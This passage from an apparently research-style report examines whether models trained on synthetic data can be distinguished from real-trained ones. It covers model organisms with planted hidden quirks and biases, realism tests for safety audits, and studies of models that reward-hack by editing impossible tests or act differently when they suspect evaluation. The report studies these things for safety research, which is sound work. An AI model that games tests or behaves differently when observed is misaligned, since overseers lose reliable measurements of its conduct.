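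A laboratory can match the two sets more closely by having a language model paraphrase each human document. The topics, facts, mistakes and approximate length stay the same, and the laboratory can put both sets in the same order, so that only the wording differs. But a model writing from scratch also chooses what to say, which examples to give and how to arrange them, and a red team might find its best evidence in those choices. A result from paraphrases therefore can't be extended to ordinary SDF documents.

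Each paraphrase should also come from a different original. Slocum and colleagues compared training on 40,000 varied documents about a claim with training on 40,000 paraphrases of a single description of it. Models trained on either set did about equally well when asked directly about the claim, but those trained on the paraphrases were much worse at applying it to related questions. If a laboratory paraphrased a few human articles thousands of times, the red team could identify the synthetic-trained model by its shallow knowledge.

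For a false claim, the laboratory could instead edit human text as little as possible. It might take real cake recipes and change only the oven temperature. People would still have written almost every word, but the rest of a recipe could conflict with the new temperature, and such conflicts would weaken the model's belief in the claim. This pair would test whether the model-written text around the claim leaves a detectable trace, but not what a model would be like if people had really believed the claim.

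Another substitute is to mix the data into an ordinary stage of training. Szablewski and colleagues did this with OLMo, an open model whose training data and procedure are public. They repeated the stage in which OLMo learns from pairs of better and worse answers, after changing or adding less than 2.5% of roughly 378,000 pairs. This makes the training procedure more realistic, but the altered answers still came from a language model, so the method can't supply the missing human data. It is more useful for training both models, with synthetic examples mixed into one run and real examples into the other.

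The amount of training required is a serious obstacle. For the cake-baking quirk, repeating the whole stage meant training on about 378,000 examples, while the methods that add the quirk afterwards used between 960 and 13,504. A test with 150 pairs needs 300 models. Because the data under study are a small part of the total, the models in a pair may also differ only slightly, and the red team may need more pairs to detect the difference.

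If none of these substitutes is good enough, the laboratory can run the test on a true subject and then use the same recipe to implant the false claim. This assumes that if the recipe leaves no telltale signs with the true subject, it will leave none with the false claim. The assumption is least safe for claims that contradict much of the base model's existing knowledge, because those are the hardest to implant.

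### Side effects of training

Training can also damage a model in ways unrelated to the intended behavior. In 2026, alignment researchers compared published model organisms with the models they were made from, and described many of them as "fried". Most had lost much of their preference coherence, which is how clear and consistent a model's choices are. They were also worse at following instructions and predicting ordinary web text. Most still did well on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, so a developer who ran only that test would have missed the damage.

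The team also found that organisms from AuditBench, a public collection of models with hidden behaviors, reproduced details from their training data unprompted. Some were trained on synthetic documents about a fictional AI model called PRISM-4 and a fictional company called Nexus. Among those based on Qwen-14B, one of the two names appeared in 15.2% of 18,584 completions. The researchers sampled 300 of the completions containing a name and judged 41% to be complete non sequiturs, because the prompt had nothing to do with AI, technology or the model's identity. This implies a rate of about 6% across all completions. About half of the non sequiturs also described the organism's hidden quirk as if it were an established fact.

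Other researchers disputed how much of this was general damage. One Qwen organism used its reasoning format correctly only 56% of the time, down from 100%. An AuditBench developer replied that the team had deliberately trained the organisms without reasoning, using a new chat format with no reasoning section, and that this probably explained the failures. The developers relied mainly on Llama organisms for their central results. Another commenter had seen reasoning models suffer badly after training on answers with empty reasoning, though with LoRA the damage varied from run to run. A third thought that most of the organisms still worked about as well as assistants as before, but that their quirks were more conspicuous than is ideal for testing auditing methods.

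The developer's explanation fits the reasoning failures well, and the leaks look more like a conspicuous quirk than a general loss of ability. Either problem would identify the model in a distinguishing test if its counterpart didn't share it. But the comparison with the starting models can't show whether synthetic data caused the problems. A model trained on 40,000 human-written documents about one real company might mention that company just as often. The name Nexus identifies the synthetic-trained model only because no human-written document contains it, so the two corpora should use the same names.

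The same caution applies to another common side effect of SDF. After the training, some models answer a question normally but then continue with random tokens or what looks like part of a web page. One team saw this in 2% to 10% of outputs from gpt-oss-120b and almost never in Kimi K2.5, both open-weight models. The team suspected that the model loses the ability to end a chat reply because the documents aren't written as chats, although adding end markers to the documents did not fix the problem. If the suspicion is right, human-written documents would cause the same problem. The trailing text could then distinguish a model trained on documents from one trained on conversations, whether or not the documents were synthetic, but it wouldn't help tell apart two models trained on documents.

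Training on the documents earlier may avoid much of the damage. Another group trained a Nemotron model on synthetic documents before its instruction training, the stage that turns a model into an assistant. They reported that the model acted on the implanted facts and was as capable as a version trained without the documents.

### Likeness to the starting model

Wang and colleagues propose a routine check for such damage. They first confirm that an organism shows the intended behavior, and then score it on four criteria:

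- general knowledge, measured with MMLU;
- chat quality, measured with MT-Bench, a set of conversations that a language model grades;
- naturalness of the written reasoning, measured by how well a judge can tell it from the starting model's;
- naturalness of the activations, measured by how many of the words decoded from the change in activations are related to the planted behavior.

On every criterion, a score of 1 means that the organism is as good as the starting model or indistinguishable from it. For written reasoning, the score is 2 × (1 − the judge's accuracy), capped at 1. It is 1 if the judge is right 50% of the time and 0.5 if the judge is right 75% of the time. The score equals 1 minus the judge's advantage, as long as the judge does no worse than chance.

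The criteria can give conflicting results. When Wang and colleagues examined a model that had learned false baking facts from synthetic documents alone, the judge was right 49.8% of the time, so the model's reasoning looked natural. But 22.5% of the words decoded from its activations were related to the planted facts.

To find out which training recipe works best, they planted three biases in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The organisms diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis too readily in women, chose aggressive treatment for young patients, or chose low doses for Asian patients. They tried supervised finetuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce a given answer, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains it to prefer one answer to another, each with and without added chat data. They also tried merging, which averages the weights of a DPO organism with those of the starting model. Of 603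 candidates, 163 showed their bias reliably enough to be scored. The table gives the average score on the four criteria and the accuracy on medical questions.

| Recipe | Age bias | Race bias | Gender bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.921 | 0.952 | 0.937 |
| SFT with chat data | 0.861 | 0.886 | 0.940 |
| DPO | 0.958 | 0.982 | 0.980 |
| DPO with chat data | 0.956 | 0.973 | 0.979 |
| DPO with merging | 0.970 | 0.987 | 0.983 |

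DPO with merging scored best for all three biases, but its lead over plain DPO is small, and the confidence intervals overlap for race and gender. The gap between DPO and SFT is larger and comes mostly from medical accuracy. Wang and colleagues recommend DPO with merging and advise against adding chat data unless there is another reason to.

All these scores measure how closely a model resembles the starting model, not how closely it resembles a real-trained model. The starting model would get a perfect score, although it has learned nothing. Merging improves the score partly by undoing some of the training. A model finetuned on human documents would also move away from its starting point, so an organism that stayed closer to that point than the real-trained model did would be unnatural too.

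Two models can have the same score and be easy to tell apart. Suppose a judge can tell the synthetic-trained model from the starting model 60% of the time because its solutions are slightly longer, and the real-trained model from the starting model 60% of the time because its solutions are slightly shorter. Both score 0.8, but their solutions differ in length from each other about twice as much as either model's differ from the starting model's. If both models instead wrote much longer solutions in the same way, both would score badly, but the red team might be unable to tell them apart.

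The judge would work just as well on a fair pair if its labeled examples came from models known to be trained on synthetic or real data. Merging could still be used if it were applied to both models in the same proportion, though it would probably shrink the differences caused by the training data as well as the misleading ones.

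## Testing the data before the models

Training hundreds of models is expensive, so it makes sense to examine the documents first. If a person or a program can sort the model-written documents about Roman concrete from the human-written ones, the laboratory learns which differences the models might pick up. It can then remove accidental differences, such as documents stopping mid-sentence, before training. Two corpora of 40,000 documents also provide thousands of test cases, while each pair of models provides only one.

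### Training a classifier as the judge

The standard method is the classifier two-sample test, which Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe in five steps.

1. Take equal numbers of synthetic and real documents and label each one with its source.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training part and a held-out part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part to predict the label.
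4. Measure how often the classifier is right on the held-out part.
5. Compare the result with guessing. If both sources have the same distribution, each verdict is a coin toss, so the number of correct verdicts follows a binomial distribution centered on 50%.

With 1,000 held-out documents, the classifier has to get at least 527 right to pass the usual 5% threshold. If its true accuracy is 55%, it will pass more than 90% of the time, but with only 100 documents it would pass about a quarter of the time.

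Holding out documents for testing leaves fewer for training, and the flexible classifiers that find subtle patterns need the most training data. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) gives this as a reason not to use the method on small datasets. It adds that the test loses power because it counts each prediction only as right or wrong. Neither problem is serious with 80,000 documents, but both would matter to a hospital with a few hundred records.

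The classifier can also help explain the difference. Lopez-Paz and Oquab trained a very small neural network to distinguish conference papers from different branches of machine learning. With about 200 held-out papers, it separated papers on Bayesian inference from papers on deep learning in all 500 trials. When both groups were about Bayesian inference, it wrongly reported a difference in only 0.2% of trials. The features it learned corresponded to recognizable vocabulary, such as "tight" and "norm" for papers on learning theory. A laboratory could do the same with its concrete documents and read the ones the classifier labels most confidently.

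All texts generated from the same outline should go into either the training set or the test set. If 50 versions of one outline are divided between the two, the classifier can score well just by recognizing the outline. A stricter check is to test the classifier on a newly generated corpus and a newly collected human one. A difference that persists there probably comes from the sources rather than from chance features of one sample.

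### Accurate for the wrong reason

A classifier uses whatever most easily separates real from synthetic data. When Lopez-Paz and Oquab tested image generators of the time, their classifiers told generated images from photographs almost perfectly, however good or bad the images looked. All the generated images contained faint checkerboard patterns. To compare the generators more usefully, they first passed every image through a network trained on natural photographs, and gave the classifiers only the features it extracted.

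The checkerboard is a genuine sign that an image is synthetic, because the generators themselves produce it. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) describes a false sign, which comes from how the images are stored. Many collections used to train detectors store photographs as JPEG files, whose compression leaves slight traces, and store generated images without such compression. A detector trained on one of these collections classified 80% of uncompressed photographs of faces as real. It classified 95% of the same photographs as real after light JPEG compression, and all of them after heavy compression. When the researchers removed the differences in compression and image size from the training data, detectors became more than 11 percentage points better at recognizing the output of unfamiliar generators.

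Two collections of real text can be easy to separate as well. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, compared C4 and FineWeb, which consist of web pages from the same public archive, filtered in similar ways. A small language model trained as a classifier identified the source of a passage 88% of the time. Two machine learning researchers who had studied examples were right 63% of the time. Without line breaks, lists and other formatting, the classifier still reached 72%. After GPT-4o-mini had rewritten both collections, the classifier reached between 66% and 83%, depending on the rewriting instructions.

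Separating a synthetic corpus from a real one with 88% accuracy would therefore not show that the classifier had found anything specific to synthetic data. The laboratory also needs to compare real sources, such as museum pages and engineering forums, to learn how much accuracy an ordinary difference in origin produces. It should then run the whole procedure on two random halves of the human corpus. If the accuracy is clearly above 50%, something is wrong with the procedure.

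### Showing the judge one of each

People who judge one text at a time vary widely in how well they recognize machine-written text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), four people with little experience of writing with language models flagged 56.7% of machine-written articles as machine-written, but also 52.5% of human ones, so their advantage was about 0.04. Five people who often used language models for writing were highly accurate. The inexperienced judges tended to treat any fancy word as a sign of AI, while the experienced ones knew which words models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". A laboratory that relies on human judges should therefore test them on documents of known origin.

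In a paired forced choice, the judge sees one synthetic and one real example in random order and must say which is which. A tendency to call everything synthetic doesn't help the judge, because exactly one of the two examples is synthetic. As with models, seeing both examples makes the task somewhat easier. On the same bell-curve assumption, a judge who classifies 75% of single documents correctly will get about 83% of pairs right, so scores from the two designs are not directly comparable.

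### The realism win rate

*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) used this design to measure how realistic safety tests look. The auditor, Petri, is a language model that sets up a situation for a second model, the target, and plays the user and any software tools the target calls. A judge, also a language model, reads one transcript of such an audit and one of real use, and ranks them by realism. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge ranks the audit as more realistic. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge cannot tell audits from real use.

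These transcripts come from evaluations, and the study trained no models on them. But a laboratory could use the same procedure on its training corpora, replacing the audit with a synthetic document and the real transcript with a human-written one.

The main experiment used five scenarios in which a user asks the target to fix code without changing the tests, but one of the tests is impossible to pass. A target that changes the test anyway is reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task. The researchers ran ten audits per scenario and compared each audit with 25 of the first author's sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the auditor, target and judge.

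When Petri generated everything itself, the average win rate was 4.6%, so the judge was right 95.4% of the time, an advantage of 0.91. The researchers then gave Petri a library of real system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), real tool definitions and real codebases. The win rate rose to 32.8%, and the judge's advantage fell to 0.34. The judge's written reasoning helps explain the change. The judge called the audit "too clean" much less often, but mentioned inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because the auditor had more trouble keeping track of the more complicated environments.

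The extra realism did not significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 hacked the tests. An older model, Sonnet 3.7, hacked them slightly more often in the more realistic audits, but the error bars were wide. So making a test much harder to recognize can leave the measured behavior about the same. Kissane and colleagues caution that this might not hold for other models and tasks, and that a model might change its behavior only when it is almost certain that it is, or isn't, being tested.

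#### How the result depends on the judge and the comparison set

A win rate depends on the judge as much as on the transcripts. In one comparison, Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2 differed greatly in how well they detected the same audits. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) has two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, judge each other's audits as well as their own. Changing the judge changed both the win rates and the ranking of two methods for making audits more realistic. But each method improved on the baseline under both judges, and combining them always worked best. Improvements measured by one judge may therefore be more trustworthy than its absolute scores.

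The choice of real transcripts matters just as much. The first author's coding sessions were mostly low-stakes, so a judge could do well by picking the more alarming transcript as the test. Kissane and colleagues therefore assembled a second set that also included real chatbot conversations involving harmful requests or users in unusual or vulnerable situations. When Sonnet 4.5 compared these real transcripts with each other, it tended to pick the harmful ones as tests. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias. When Sonnet 4.5 rated single transcripts from 0 to 10, it judged some of the ordinary coding sessions to be tests, sometimes with high confidence.

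*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) uses two remedies. The model misbehaves in 10 of the 30 real comparison sessions, so misbehavior alone doesn't identify an audit. Each audit also continues a real session, and the main measure is how far the audit's win rate falls below that of the session it continues. A laboratory could adapt this for its documents by measuring how often human-written articles lose to other human-written articles. If the judge regularly calls polished museum pages synthetic, a synthetic museum page that loses equally often is no less realistic than a real one.

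Kissane and colleagues also tried showing the judge one audit among many real transcripts, but abandoned this because the judge seemed to look for the odd one out. In audits that tested for flattery, it cited the audit's much greater length, although long conversations are not especially typical of tests. Using pairs makes this shortcut harder, but doesn't remove a consistent difference in length between audits and real transcripts.

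#### Realistic parts and realistic wholes

In companion work, researchers tried to improve the simulated user's messages. They collected real opening messages from WildChat, had a model write a short description of each, and trained or prompted base models to turn the descriptions back into messages. The resulting messages were much harder to tell from real ones than those of an ordinary chat model. When Petri could use one of these models, the win rate of its opening messages rose from 23% to 47%, but the win rate of whole transcripts did not improve.

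The judge's reasoning again pointed to the cause. It cited unrealistic user behavior in 7% of transcripts instead of 21%, but still often said that the conversation followed too neat a story or was obviously probing a harmful subject. It rarely mentioned a neat story when it mistook a real conversation for a test, so this trait does seem to help distinguish tests from real conversations. Synthetic training documents could have the same weakness. Each sentence in an article about volcanic ash might pass for human writing even if few people would organize the article that way.

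In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the task from the effect of the simulation. They took logs of AISI's own work with Claude Code, had a model summarize the task in each, and ran the same tasks in a simulator based on Petri that closely imitates Claude Code. When asked which of two transcripts came from an evaluation, most models did worse than chance. The best, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. But when the simulator ran scenarios that offered a chance to sabotage safety research, every model identified these as evaluations more often than not, and the models often mentioned the high stakes in their reasoning.

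The matched tasks serve the same purpose as asking a generator for one counterpart to each human document. They show that a good simulation can come close to passing as real when the subject is the same. The match was incomplete because all the real transcripts came from Sonnet 4.5, while the simulated ones came from whichever model was judging. A model that recognized its own way of working could have used that as a clue.

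### From separable data to separable models

Mansour and Heckel provide direct evidence that differences between corpora can survive training. They trained a classifier to distinguish three web collections, then gave it text generated by three language models, each trained on one of the collections. Although it had not been trained on any output from these models, the classifier identified the right collection for 89.15% of their passages, nearly as high as the 89.76% it achieved on passages from the collections themselves.

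This comes close to a distinguishing test, but all three collections consisted of web pages. The models were also trained from scratch on 350 billion to 2.5 trillion tokens, whereas the Roman concrete models share a base model and are each trained on about 20 million more tokens. With only one model per collection, the experiment can't show how reliably such traces appear. A smaller experiment in the same study finetuned a Qwen model on 30,000 answers written by GPT-4o. A strong classifier could tell Qwen's answers from GPT-4o's 97.4% of the time before the finetuning and 79.8% of the time afterwards. The synthetic data had clearly changed Qwen's answers, but a model trained on human answers would be needed to show how a counterpart trained on real data differs.

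The Stanford researchers trained two nearly matched models to imitate how people reply on Reddit, one on 10,000 synthetic replies and the other on about 10,000 real ones, with the same algorithm and computing budget. The training rewarded each model for replies similar in meaning to those in its dataset. The reward rose steadily on the synthetic data and hardly at all on the real data. This is consistent with the narrow range of the synthetic replies, since less varied replies are easier to imitate. The origin of the data therefore affected the course of training, but the researchers did not test whether anyone could tell the finished models apart.

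*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* includes image experiments that tested both how easily real and generated images could be told apart and how well models trained on them performed. A model captioned 10,400 photographs of big cats and bears from ImageNet, a standard image collection, and four recent image generators produced 32,200 counterparts from the captions. Within each kind of animal, a network that had never been trained on ImageNet separated the real images from the generated ones almost perfectly. But the paper describes no step to equalize file formats, and ImageNet also supplied the JPEG photographs in the collection that misled the detectors of Grommelt and colleagues, so some of the accuracy could come from differences in compression.

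If synthetic and real images hardly overlap, a model can learn one rule for the synthetic images and the opposite rule for the real ones. The paper's deliberately mistrained classifier did this, getting as few as 0.5% of the synthetic images wrong but 99.25% of the real ones. Under ordinary training, the two error rates were correlated across 90 networks of 14 types. For one generator, error on synthetic images explained 92% of the variation in error on real ones.

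A simpler experiment from the same paper suggests when separation does harm. The researchers trained networks to divide points in a plane into two classes, and gradually moved the synthetic points away from the real ones. When they moved the synthetic points along the boundary between the classes, the typical network still classified real points much better than chance, even after the two sets stopped overlapping. Moving them across the boundary instead removed one class from the training data, and the networks soon did no better than chance. For the hospital, whether its synthetic records leave out cases that doctors will meet therefore matters more than whether the records are recognizable as synthetic.

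### When the judge finds no difference

A judge can fail to tell two sources apart because it is weak. On one set of prompts, Mansour and Heckel's small classifier could not distinguish GPT-4o's answers from DeepSeek-V3's, and was wrong 48.7% of the time. A much larger classifier was wrong only 30% of the time on the same task. Both classifiers did better on other sets of prompts. A laboratory that had tried only the small classifier on the first set would have wrongly concluded that the two sources were the same.

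Even an excellent judge of single documents can miss differences that add up across a corpus, so the laboratory should also compare the corpora as wholes. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, propose a method for screening a corpus of unknown origin before training. It uses three statistics:

- the variety of the vocabulary;
- how sharply the frequency of phrases falls off from common to rare ones;
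- how much three small language models disagree about the predictability of a document, because they tend to agree more about generated text.

The method measures how far the corpus is from a sample of text written before generative models were common, allowing for the three statistics' normal variation and correlations. In small experiments, the score ranked corpora by their share of synthetic text, and did nearly as well when the text came from generator families that weren't used to develop it. A simple way of setting the alarm threshold produced four times as many false alarms as intended, and a more careful one brought the rate close to the target. Legal, clinical and programming text needs its own thresholds because people also write repetitively in these fields.

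A laboratory could apply the same statistics to its two corpora. The method calculates them for each document and then averages them, leaving out the most extreme values. This is suited to detecting a faint pattern that runs through the whole corpus. But it could miss a leftover chatbot phrase in one document out of a thousand, and it would miss an invented name that appears once in each of many documents. Counting names and phrases across the whole corpus would catch both.

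## Tests that only query the models

A red team that receives only the finished models has to find its evidence in their answers. In the published experiment closest to the distinguishing test, Wu and colleagues sent 200 texts to a small model and used its average confidence in its answers to decide whether it had been trained on synthetic data.

### Reference models and a threshold

Wu and colleagues mainly audited text classifiers, which sort texts into categories and give a probability for each. One task was to label film reviews as positive or negative. An auditor who suspects a developer trained such a classifier on generated reviews takes these steps.

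1. Collect real reviews, and have a language model write synthetic ones. The auditor needs both because the developer keeps the training data secret.
2. Train reference models: ten classifiers on real reviews alone, and ten on synthetic reviews or a mixture.
3. Choose n labeled reviews as queries, either all synthetic or all real, and send them to every reference model.
4. Compute each reference model's average confidence in the correct labels, and find the threshold τ that best separates the two kinds of model.
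5. Send the same queries to the suspect classifier and compare its average with τ.

If p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that a classifier gives to the correct label yᵢ of query xᵢ, then

average confidence = (1/n) Σᵢ p(yᵢ | xᵢ).

A classifier is likely to be more confident on the kind of text it was trained on. If the queries are synthetic, the auditor therefore calls the suspect synthetic-trained when its average confidence is above τ. If the queries are real, the auditor calls it synthetic-trained when the average is below τ. Suppose that on 200 synthetic reviews the real-trained reference models average 0.90 and the synthetic-trained ones average 0.96. With τ = 0.93, a suspect that averages 0.95 counts as synthetic-trained.

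The auditor can also use entropy, which measures how evenly a classifier spreads its probability over the categories j:

average entropy = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ p(j | xᵢ) log p(j | xᵢ).

A split of 99% to 1% has an entropy of 0.06, and a split of 60% to 40% has an entropy of 0.67. Low entropy means high confidence, so the comparisons with the threshold are the reverse of those for confidence. Entropy doesn't depend on whether the classifier chose the correct label.

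### What the audit found

The classifiers were finetuned versions of BERT and DistilBERT, small language models released years before ChatGPT. Their general training probably included no text from modern language models, so the contrast between real-trained and synthetic-trained classifiers is cleaner than it would be with a current base model. Besides film reviews, the tasks were sorting news articles by topic and detecting spam. The synthetic data came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Mistral-7B and ChatGLM3-6B, which wrote film reviews from a title, a plot outline and a required verdict, and paraphrased real articles and emails.

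Some synthetic-trained classifiers learned only from one generator's text, others from a mixture in which that text made up 10% to 100% of the data, and others from a random mixture of real text and the output of all four generators. In each scenario, the auditor had to classify 50 real-trained and 50 synthetic-trained targets, so guessing would be right half the time. The targets and the reference models learned from separate data, and the researchers used different prompts to generate each group's synthetic text.

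Like pairs of models that share corpora, the 100 targets are not independent trials. The targets trained on real text all learned from random samples of the same pool, and each target trained on a single generator's text drew on one generated pool.

A test with 200 synthetic queries had an average accuracy of 88.2% on DistilBERT classifiers trained only on synthetic data and 86.8% on those trained on mixtures with one generator's text. A test with real queries, which the researchers judged by entropy, had an accuracy of 93.2% on the classifiers trained only on synthetic data but 67.5% on those trained on mixtures, so its advantage fell from 0.86 to 0.35.

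The likely reason is that a classifier trained on a mixture has also learned from real text. If 90% of its training reviews were real, it probably handles a real review much as a classifier trained only on real reviews does. Synthetic queries still work because a little synthetic text seems enough to make a classifier more confident on such text. The generators wrote each text to match a given label, and a model told to write a positive review tends to write a plainly positive one. When Wu and colleagues plotted the texts, the categories were more clearly separated in the synthetic data than in the real data, which would make synthetic text easy to learn from a few examples. They present this explanation as speculation and did not test it separately.

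The clear separation would also explain why the confidence scores are so useful. Both kinds of classifier usually label synthetic reviews correctly, so they differ more in their confidence than in their labels. With 200 synthetic queries, an auditor who saw only the labels and counted the correct ones was right about 76.5% of the time, compared with 87.0% for an auditor who saw the confidence scores. The auditor's accuracy also rose with more queries, from 62.4% with 10 to 92.4% with 200 for spam classifiers trained on mixtures with GPT-3.5 text.

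A red team with two models could do better and wouldn't need a threshold. It could send the synthetic queries to both and pick the more confident one as the model trained on synthetic data. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, 88% accuracy with one model corresponds to about 95% with two.

### Models that write summaries

Wu and colleagues also audited models that write text, for which the auditor needed only the output text. They finetuned BART, another small language model, on 5,000 real news articles paired with summaries that were either human-written or a generator's paraphrases of human-written ones. The auditor gave each model 200 other articles, compared its summaries with human-written summaries of the same articles, and classified the model as trained on synthetic data if they matched poorly.

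Using ROUGE-L, a score based on the word sequences that two texts share, the auditor was right 88.0% of the time on average. Its accuracy was 99.0% for models trained only on synthetic summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. When the training data combined real summaries with the output of all four generators, accuracy ranged from 73.4% to 85.2%, depending on the news collection and the score.

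A red team could apply this method to the Roman concrete models by asking both how harbor walls survive and comparing their answers with human-written passages. But in the experiment, the human-written summaries came from the same news outlets as the training data. A model trained on human-written summaries from another newspaper might also match those summaries poorly, so the red team should check the method on reference models trained on real text from other sources.

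The film-review experiment included a similar check. The targets were trained on IMDB reviews and the reference models on Rotten Tomatoes reviews, and accuracy stayed about the same. In most cases, it also did when the auditor and the developer used different generators for their synthetic reviews. Wu and colleagues suggest that different language models produce similar synthetic data, and recommend using several generators for the reference models.

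The audit is cheap at this scale. Training 20 reference classifiers cost between $1.34 and $1.82 in rented computing time, and training 20 summarizers cost about $13. An auditor with little data can still get useful results. In one test with film reviews, cutting each reference model's training data to a third lowered accuracy from 93.8% to 87.0%.

### Tuned queries

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. An auditor with white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights, can feed in embeddings that match no real token. Wu and colleagues started with five such queries and a small neural network that takes as input the probabilities a classifier returns for them. They adjusted the queries and the network together until the network could distinguish reference models trained on real data from those trained on synthetic data,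 and then sent the finished queries to the target models.

This method was right 94.4% of the time on average. For DistilBERT classifiers, it reached 98.9% when the training data were all synthetic, 96.2% for mixtures with one generator's text and 89.2% for mixtures with all four. The method used 100 reference classifiers instead of 20, which raised the cost to between $6.70 and $9.10. Training a program to read the weights directly did little better than guessing, so the weights were useful here mainly for improving the auditor's queries.

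### What stands between this and a large language model

Wu and colleagues left out large language models because they considered training reference models from scratch too expensive. A distinguishing test is cheaper because both models share a known base, so the red team only has to repeat the finetuning. For the Roman concrete pair, each of 20 reference models would need a training run of about 20 million tokens. The red team would also have to decide what to measure in a large model's answers, which vary much more than a classifier's labels.

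No developer in the experiment tried to hide the origin of the data. A developer who expected an audit could return labels without probabilities, or rescale the probabilities so that a threshold based on the reference models no longer applied. Comparing a model's confidence on synthetic queries with its confidence on real ones might still work after rescaling. Wu and colleagues mention mixing the two kinds of query as possible future work.

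An accuracy of 88% may also be too low to justify accusing a developer. Suppose that one developer in ten used synthetic data, and that the audit is wrong equally often about both kinds of model. Among 1,000 models, it would correctly flag 88 of the 100 trained on synthetic data and wrongly flag 108 of the 900 trained on real data, so more than half of the accusations would be false.

### Telling a student from its teacher

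Research on larger language models has focused on distillation, in which a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The student is a synthetic-trained model, and the teacher is its generator.

Hasan studied how well testers can tell a student model's answers from its teacher's. A student meets the standard of bounded behavioral indistinguishability if, for a given distribution of prompts, no tester in the chosen class can achieve an advantage greater than ε within the query and computing budgets. Nobody can try every possible tester, so Hasan proposes several kinds that receive different information.

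- **The prompt alone.** This tester should do no better than chance. If it does, the experiment has leaked the answer.
- **The response alone.** This can reveal habits of length, style or formatting.
- **The prompt and the response.** This tester can judge whether the answer fits the question in the way the teacher's answers do.
- **Embeddings of the text.** In this case the embeddings are numerical summaries of a whole passage, and they show whether the two models differ in meaning as well as in wording.
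- **Policy decisions.** This tester sees only facts such as whether the model refused, gave a warning or recommended a professional.
- **Both models' responses to one prompt.** A language model acts as judge and picks the teacher's.

The experiment used two families of open models, Qwen and Llama. The teachers had about 3 billion parameters, the Qwen student had 0.5 billion, and the Llama student had 1 billion. Hasan finetuned each student on its teacher's answers to 4,000 prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. The table shows the accuracy of two testers that received both the prompt and the response, one built on DistilBERT and the other on RoBERTa, a similar small model.

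| Student | Tester | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | DistilBERT | 77.8% | 59.8% |
| Qwen | RoBERTa | 58.4% | 55.3% |
| Llama | DistilBERT | 64.9% | 54.5% |
| Llama | RoBERTa | 65.7% | 49.9% |

Training on the teacher's answers made the students harder to tell from their teachers, but how much harder depends on the tester. Someone who tried only RoBERTa on the trained Llama student would have concluded that it was indistinguishable from its teacher, although DistilBERT still had an advantage of 0.09.

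Hasan also had a Llama model judge pairs of Qwen answers, showing it each pair in both orders and keeping only the prompts on which it chose the same answer both times. The judge was consistent on only 64% of the prompts before training and 53% afterwards, and its accuracy on these fell from 65.8% to 58.1%. If the other prompts count as guesses, its advantage fell from about 0.20 to 0.09. The remaining advantage was largest for prompts about style and formatting, prompts with typos or unusual phrasing, technical questions and coding. A red team with a limited number of queries might therefore begin with formatting instructions instead of general knowledge.

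A distinguishing test would compare the student with another student trained on human answers. Hasan had no such student, so the experiment can't show how much of the change came from the teacher's text. Training on any good answers might make a small model resemble a larger one. Each result also comes from a single student, however many prompts it answered.

### Identifying the teacher

An auditor may want to know which teacher a student learned from. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, answer this by comparing the student with an earlier version of itself. They send a set of prompts to each candidate teacher, collect the responses, and measure how well the student and the earlier version predict them. This requires token probabilities, so it is a grey-box method in the terms used here. A response's score is

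score = ℓ(earlier version) − ℓ(student),

where ℓ is the average negative log-probability per token, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. The candidate with the highest average score is the likely teacher.

The comparison matters because some teachers write text that any model finds easy to predict. Suppose ℓ falls from 1.20 to 0.90 on teacher X's responses and from 1.00 to 0.85 on teacher Y's. The student predicts Y's text better, but it has improved twice as much on X's, so X is more likely to be its teacher.

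Rawat and colleagues finetuned four small models on the outputs of three teachers, using about 1,000 examples each time, and kept the 19 students that had improved at mathematics. The method picked the right teacher from four candidates for all 19, even though the testers' prompts were different from the training prompts. Using the student's predictions alone, without the earlier version, identified the right teacher in 28.6% of cases when the teacher was a Llama model and in none when it was one of the other two. In a separate run with one small student and each of the three teachers, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher correctly.

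The method also worked on seven public models, picking DeepSeek-R1 out of ten candidates every time. The developers had disclosed that the models learned from DeepSeek-R1 or from data it generated. When Rawat and colleagues gave the testers only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, without the reasoning, accuracy fell to zero. This seriously limits auditors, because many commercial providers hide their models' full reasoning.

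Unusual instructions to the teacher can also hide the signal. When a Llama teacher wrote its solutions in a special format that the testers didn't know about, the method identified it for only two of four students. That rose to three after the researchers showed each candidate teacher a few of the student's answers as examples to follow. The earlier version must also be similar enough to the student. For some students that already had instruction training, using a base model without that training as the earlier version reduced accuracy from 100% to zero.

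#### Deciding whether there was a teacher at all

Identification assumes that the true teacher is among the candidates. Without that assumption, the auditor also has to decide whether any candidate is the teacher. Rawat and colleagues use the gap between the two highest average scores, because a candidate that is clearly ahead is probably the teacher. The auditor concludes that the teacher is among the candidates when the gap exceeds a threshold learned from students with known teachers.

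They tested this on each of the 19 students with two sets of prompts. For each set, they ran the test once with the true teacher among the candidates and once without it. Guessing would be right half the time. When they set the threshold without using one type of student and tested it on that type, accuracy was 82.9%. When they left out one teacher instead, accuracy on that teacher's students was only 60.5%. The advantage dropped from 0.66 to 0.21.

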